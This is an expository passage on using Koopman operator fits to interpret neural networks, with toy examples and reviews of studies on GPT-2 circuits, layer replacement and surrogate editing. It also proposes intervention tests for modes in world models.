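A Koopman fit to a trained network can lead to three claims: that the matrix predicts the network's states, that its modes correspond to meaningful variables, and that its modes are parts of the network's computation. Accurate forecasts on new rollouts, along with residual checks, are enough for the claim about prediction. To show that a mode corresponds to a variable, such as the distance to an obstacle, the analyst has to test whether its eigenfunction tracks that variable in new situations better than other directions in the latent space do. KANN's word-related modes are evidence of this kind. To support the claim about computation, the analyst has to intervene on the mode inside the original network and check whether the network's later states and outputs change as the matrix predicts.

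A small example shows how the first two claims can hold while the third fails. Suppose a world model stores a robot's battery level in two memory entries, h₁ and h₂. Both start at the same value and shrink by 5 percent per step, and the decoder reads only h₁. Every recorded state has h₁ = h₂, so least squares cannot tell the entries apart, and the pseudoinverse splits the weight between them:

```
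next h₁  =  0.475 h₁ + 0.475 h₂
next h₂  =  0.475 h₁ + 0.475 h₂
```

The eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0. The forecasts are perfect, and the mode with eigenvalue 0.95 follows the battery level exactly. But according to this matrix, setting h₂ to zero would halve the next h₁, while in the network it would leave h₁ and the output unchanged. This error would not show up in any recording of the undisturbed network.

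### One rotation, two networks

Even a perfect fit leaves open how a network carries out its dynamics. Suppose that an invertible map T translates the states of a network F into those of a network G, so that G(T(x)) = T(F(x)). If φ is an eigenfunction of F with eigenvalue λ, then ψ(y) = φ(T⁻¹(y)) is an eigenfunction of G with the same eigenvalue:

```
ψ(G(y))  =  φ(T⁻¹(G(y)))  =  φ(F(T⁻¹(y)))  =  λ φ(T⁻¹(y))  =  λ ψ(y)
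```

The two networks therefore share all their Koopman eigenvalues, however different their weights are.

Two networks can both keep track of a pointer that turns 45 degrees per step through eight positions. The first has two units, which hold the cosine and sine of the pointer's angle, and it multiplies them by a rotation matrix at each step. The second has eight units in a ring, with only one active at a time, and at each step the active unit passes its activity to the next. Each position corresponds to exactly one state in each network, so the states of one network can be translated into the states of the other and back. The two Koopman operators therefore have the same eight eigenvalues, spaced 45 degrees apart on the unit circle.

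The networks respond differently to damage, but the spectrum contains no information about this difference. If we silence the first unit of the rotating network, the second unit's value is multiplied by 0.707 at every step, and after a full turn only 6 percent is left. If we silence one unit of the ring, nothing changes until the activity reaches that unit, where it disappears.

A plain DMD fit would return two eigenvalues for the first network and eight for the second, but this difference comes from the dictionary. The first network's other six eigenvalues belong to powers of (cosine + i·sine), which plain DMD leaves out.

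### When the invariance is useful

This invariance is useful for comparing models. Renumbering a network's hidden units moves almost every weight without changing what the network does, so a unit-by-unit comparison would wrongly show a difference.

*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2024) uses Koopman eigenvalues to compare how networks change during training. The state is the network's weights, and each training step is a time step. The comparison relies on a theorem that two systems approaching stable fixed points are equivalent exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues match. Equivalent here means that an invertible continuous map translates one system into the other.

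Redman and colleagues first tested two optimisation methods, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, which are equivalent under a known nonlinear change of variables. The fitted eigenvalues overlapped closely. When they randomly shuffled the eigenvalues between the two methods, 25 percent of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the difference was not significant. For a third method that is not equivalent to either, no shuffle gave a difference as large as the real one.

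They then trained digit classifiers with 5, 10 and 40 hidden units. The spectra were similar for 10 and 40 units but looked different for 5. They concluded that going from 10 to 40 units improves accuracy mainly by adding capacity, not by changing the training dynamics. The evidence here is more mixed. The shuffling test did not separate even the 5-unit networks from the 40-unit ones, since 55 percent of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one. But a second test, on the distances across 25 networks of each width, found significant differences.

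The theorem compares complete spectra, but a fit contains only the part that its dictionary can represent. For example, the maps x → 0.5x and x → 0.25x are equivalent in the theorem's sense, because y = x|x| turns the first into the second, but plain DMD gives 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The second map also has an eigenfunction for 0.5, but it is a signed square root, a fractional power that smooth dictionaries leave out. A mismatch between fitted spectra is therefore good evidence of different dynamics only if the translation between the networks is smooth in both directions and the dictionaries are comparable.

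### A recovery theorem for the spectrum

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) ask whether a Koopman spectrum could provide what interpretability research lacks, a description of a network that does not depend on the method used to find it. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool, express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Training one twice on the same activations with different random seeds can give substantially different features.

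Like Kayal and Dashti, they treat a transformer's layers as time steps. The state x is one token's hidden state, and the control u is what the layer's attention mechanism adds to it, which includes information from other tokens. For a dictionary Ψ of N functions, written here as a column, they fit

```
Ψ(next x)  ≈  A Ψ(x) + B u
```

Their main theorem concerns the difference between the eigenvalues of the A fitted to M samples and those of the true A. With probability at least 1 − δ, and after matching the two lists in the best order,

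```
largest eigenvalue error  ≤  c · κ L² (1 + ‖A‖) / η · √( (N + log(1/δ)) / M )
```

Here c is a constant, and κ measures how far A is from having perpendicular eigenvectors (it is 1 for a normal matrix). G is the matrix of average products of dictionary functions, and η is its smallest eigenvalue. L limits how often extreme values occur. The error falls in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as much data halves it. Dhor and Chen also prove that no method can converge faster in general.

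The theorem has demanding assumptions. The dictionary must be closed under the layer's dynamics for every control. The controls must vary in all directions and be uncorrelated with the lifted state. A must have a full set of eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues must be separated by a minimum gap. A second version doesn't require the gap, but it introduces an extra factor of 2N − 1 and applies only to the eigenvalues. Recovering individual modes still requires the gap.

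Dhor and Chen recorded up to 400,000 transitions on Wikipedia text from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. Their dictionary included both the directions in which the hidden states vary most and waves in random directions, and they reduced the controls to 64 dimensions. They fitted a separate matrix for each layer they studied. A single matrix for all layers predicted new transitions with a relative error of 0.433, compared with 0.263 for the separate matrices.

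The true eigenvalues are unknown, so they fitted A to two separate halves of the data and compared the resulting eigenvalues. With 32 dictionary functions, the largest difference fell as M to the power −0.286. At that rate, halving the difference takes about 11 times as much data, rather than the four times the theory predicts. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger model, the exponent was −0.506, which matches the theory, but the median difference between matched eigenvalues fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.338.

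Agreement between the halves measures only the error from limited data. In the earlier example with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, both halves would give the same wrong eigenvalue, 0.7. The GPT-2 dictionary was clearly not closed, since the best linear prediction of its next values had a relative error of 0.301 at mid-depth. More data would not remove the resulting bias, as Dhor and Chen acknowledge.

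The condition on the controls also fails. The attention output depends partly on the hidden state, and in GPT-2 small the strongest correlation between a combination of controls and a combination of dictionary values was 0.82. When Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part of the controls before fitting, the spectrum moved by 6.8 times the difference between halves. They regard this as the sharpest open modelling question in their framework and report both versions. The spectrum therefore depends on the dictionary and the treatment of the controls as well as on the network, so it is less intrinsic to the model than the title suggests.

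Comparing models raised a related problem. Dhor and Chen counted two models as different when their spectra differed by more than the spectra from two halves of one model's data. By this test, the models differed in all 36 comparisons between model families, but also in all nine comparisons between copies of one small model trained from different random seeds. Still, a random pair of seed copies had closer spectra than a random pair from different families about 75 percent of the time. The spectra therefore contain some information about the architecture, but a useful threshold would have to be based on the distances between seed copies.

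One eigenvalue seemed to have a clear meaning. The length of GPT-2 small's hidden state grows by a factor of 1.111 per layer, and when Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the length to the dictionary, the largest eigenvalue above one was 1.137. The matches were about as close in the other two models they tested. However, when a quantity grows by a constant factor, its logarithm grows by a constant amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of one. Adding the logarithm therefore doesn't explain the match by itself. A useful control would be to report the same eigenvalue without the logarithm in the dictionary.

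### The indirect-object circuit

To test whether the modes correspond to known parts of a computation, Dhor and Chen used indirect-object identification, the task of continuing sentences like "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a bag to" with "Ana". Earlier researchers traced GPT-2 small's ability to do this task to a circuit of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some of these heads, including induction heads, help detect that "Ben" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name-mover heads away from "Ben", the subject of the second clause, and the name-mover heads then copy "Ana" to the output.

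A Koopman mode in this analysis is a pattern of dictionary values, so Dhor and Chen first had to translate it into a direction in the hidden state. They fitted a linear map from the 128 dictionary values back to the 768 hidden-state entries. On new states, the map had a median relative error of 0.231, so it recovered most of the state but lost some detail. This error measures only the translation, not how well A predicts the next layer. A poor translation alone could have made the modes fail the test.

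The test used layer 9 and 4,096 prompts. If the circuit corresponded to a few modes, those modes should span the directions in which its heads write. But even 96 of the 128 modes had an alignment of only 0.260 with the name-mover heads, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8. Alignment with the S-inhibition and induction heads was about 0.3.

Dhor and Chen next removed selected directions from the original network's hidden state and measured how much this reduced the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. They chose the modes that contributed most to this difference and compared them with principal directions, along which the hidden states vary most.

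| Directions removed | Koopman modes | Principal directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 60% | at most 7% |
| 32 | 41% | 67% | at most 7% |

The modes clearly contain information that the network uses. But the ablations remove different amounts of the state, even though each removes eight directions. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain about 1 percent of the variance on average, while the eight leading principal directions contain as much as any eight directions can. The random control is therefore easy to beat, and the principal directions are hard to beat. Matching the size of the disturbance would make both comparisons fairer.

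The selected modes were also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the fit on independent data, the spaces spanned by the top 16 modes had a median agreement of only 0.290. Their theory gives a reason to expect this, since they roughly estimate that its guarantee for modes in GPT-2 small requires 6.4 × 10¹⁶ samples, compared with 10 million for eigenvalues.

They also prove that for a stable linear system with distinct eigenvalues, driven by uncorrelated inputs, the modes can't all coincide with the principal directions unless the matrix is normal, because principal directions are always perpendicular and the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not. The theorem does not determine which set is more useful. In a separate experiment, principal directions predicted the state one layer later better than modes did. Their advantage was about four times smaller at nine layers, but it never reversed.

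Dhor and Chen conclude that the spectrum is a coarse fingerprint of the model and does not break its computation into mechanisms a person can read. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for this circuit and this dictionary. A recurrent world model could give a different result, because it applies the same transition at every step, while GPT-2 applies each layer's matrix only once.

### Replacing a layer

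Another way to test a fitted matrix is to put it inside the network. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, did this with a small classifier that assigns points in the yin-yang symbol to one of its two halves. The original network had an accuracy of 98.4 percent. Replacing its last hidden layer with a fitted matrix reduced the accuracy to 97.3 percent. Replacing the first hidden layer instead reduced it to 91.3 percent, and replacing the second reduced it to 75.8 percent, about halfway between guessing and the original accuracy.

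Aswani and colleagues replaced a layer with a linear operator, but their modified network contains more nonlinear layers than the original. A single layer gives only one transition to fit, so they inserted ten extra nonlinear layers before it and trained them so that the network's output hardly changed. The linear operator took the activations of these extra layers as time delays and predicted the output of the layer it replaced.

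These extra activations made a large difference in a digit classifier with an original accuracy of 97.2 percent. Replacing its last hidden layer gave 95.8 percent accuracy with the delay setting at ten, but only 28.2 percent with it at one. With the setting at ten, the rest of the network could work with the surrogate's predictions, which is stronger evidence of accurate prediction than a small average error. But this doesn't show that the original layer used the surrogate's modes. The eight-unit ring never computed a cosine, yet we could replace it with the two-unit rotation, plus a translator on each side, without affecting the rest of the network.

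### Editing a surrogate

Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, used a surrogate to remove a class from a classifier's predictions. They trained the surrogate, made up of an encoder, a matrix and a decoder, to turn the activations of the network's first layer into those of its second-to-last layer. The original final layer then classified the result. This hybrid classified 98.5 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.0 percent for the original network.

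In the encoded space, the activations for each digit form a tight cluster. To remove the digit 4, they identified its cluster, used the inverse matrix to find the corresponding inputs, and changed the matrix so that these inputs landed in the cluster for 9. Accuracy on fours fell from 98.3 percent to zero, and the same procedure worked for ones and sevens. They report that performance on the other digits did not suffer. On a three-class version of the yin-yang task, where the clusters are looser, the edits worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the class to be removed between 63 and 85 percent.

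The edit changes only the surrogate, so the original network still recognises fours. The result shows that the first layer's activations, after encoding, already separate the fours well enough for one matrix to redirect them, but not how the layers in between recognise a four. A rule that changes every predicted 4 to a 9 would also reduce the accuracy on fours to zero, without modelling the network's interior.

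The surrogate's intermediate steps are also a weak guide to the original layers, because training used only the first and second-to-last sets of activations. The matrix is the product of k equal steps, and the designer chooses k. Aswani and Jabari found that the intermediate states become topologically simpler at each step, as they do in the real network, but many different paths between the same endpoints would also become simpler.

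To learn something about the original network, an analyst would have to make the same edit in that network. For example, the surrogate might predict that a certain change to the first layer's activations turns a four into a nine. The analyst could make that change in the original network, run its own remaining layers, and check whether the prediction holds.

### Testing a mode inside a world model

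For a world model, the most direct test is to shift the latent state along one mode and let the original network continue the rollout. If x₀ is the starting state and δ the shift, the analyst runs the network from x₀ and from x₀ + δ and compares the difference with the prediction:

```
predicted difference at step t  =  Σⱼ λⱼᵗ [ φⱼ(x₀ + δ) − φⱼ(x₀) ] vⱼ
```

Dhor and Chen derive a similar formula for shifts in the lifted state and say that the natural next experiment is to test it on a real transformer.

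The formula includes all modes because a shift along one eigenmode can excite a different one. In the two-variable map x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁², the eigenmode for 0.81 points along x₂. If we add 0.1 to x₂, the resulting difference is 0.05 after one step and 0.025 after two. It shrinks by a factor of 0.5 per step instead of 0.81 because the eigenfunction for 0.81 is x₁², which a change in x₂ does not affect. An analyst who expected a factor of 0.81 would reject a correct decomposition. A better test uses a shift that changes the chosen eigenfunction and leaves the others nearly constant. Such a shift does not always exist. For example, where x₁ is nonzero, no small shift can change x₁ without also changing x₁², so the analyst has to test those modes together.

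Suppose the fit to a walking robot's world model contains the eigenvalue pair 0.95·exp(±0.4i), which has a period of 15.7 steps. After a shift along this mode, the difference between the shifted and unshifted rollouts should complete about one turn in 16 steps and shrink to 44 percent of its original size. The decoded images should differ by the pattern that the eigenmode predicts, perhaps a leg swinging ahead of and then behind its usual position. If the difference instead disappears within three steps, the network doesn't sustain this oscillation by itself. The original recordings may have contained it only because the policy's actions were periodic.

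If the fit treats actions as inputs, both rollouts need the same actions. If it describes the model and policy together, the policy should react to each rollout separately. In a Dreamer-style model, the analyst should shift the continuous memory and average over many random draws, since the matrix predicts averages. The shift should be no larger than the mode's normal variation. Halving the shift should roughly halve the response to a pure mode. If it doesn't, the test may have pushed the network into states it never learned.

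Random shifts show how much of the result is specific to the mode. The analyst can make comparable ones by scaling differences between pairs of recorded states to the size of δ. Shifts of the same size along principal directions are a harder comparison. The whole curve matters because almost any shift eventually decays at the rate of the slowest mode it contains. An equal mixture of modes with eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.5 is already 96 percent slow mode after five steps. A shift along the slow mode alone should follow the predicted curve from the first step.

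Changing the same eigenfunction in more than one way also helps. In the battery example, raising h₁ alone and raising h₂ alone change the slow eigenfunction by the same amount, so the matrix predicts the same long-run effect. In the real network, only raising h₁ affects the output. If the only test had raised both entries together, the decomposition would have passed, and the test would have missed this difference between h₁ and h₂.

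If a mode passes these tests, the analyst has good evidence that the network maintains the corresponding variable and that its predictions depend on it, but still doesn't know which weights are responsible. Shifting the pointer's phase would give the same results in the two-unit rotation and the eight-unit ring, and the analyst could tell them apart only by intervening on individual units.
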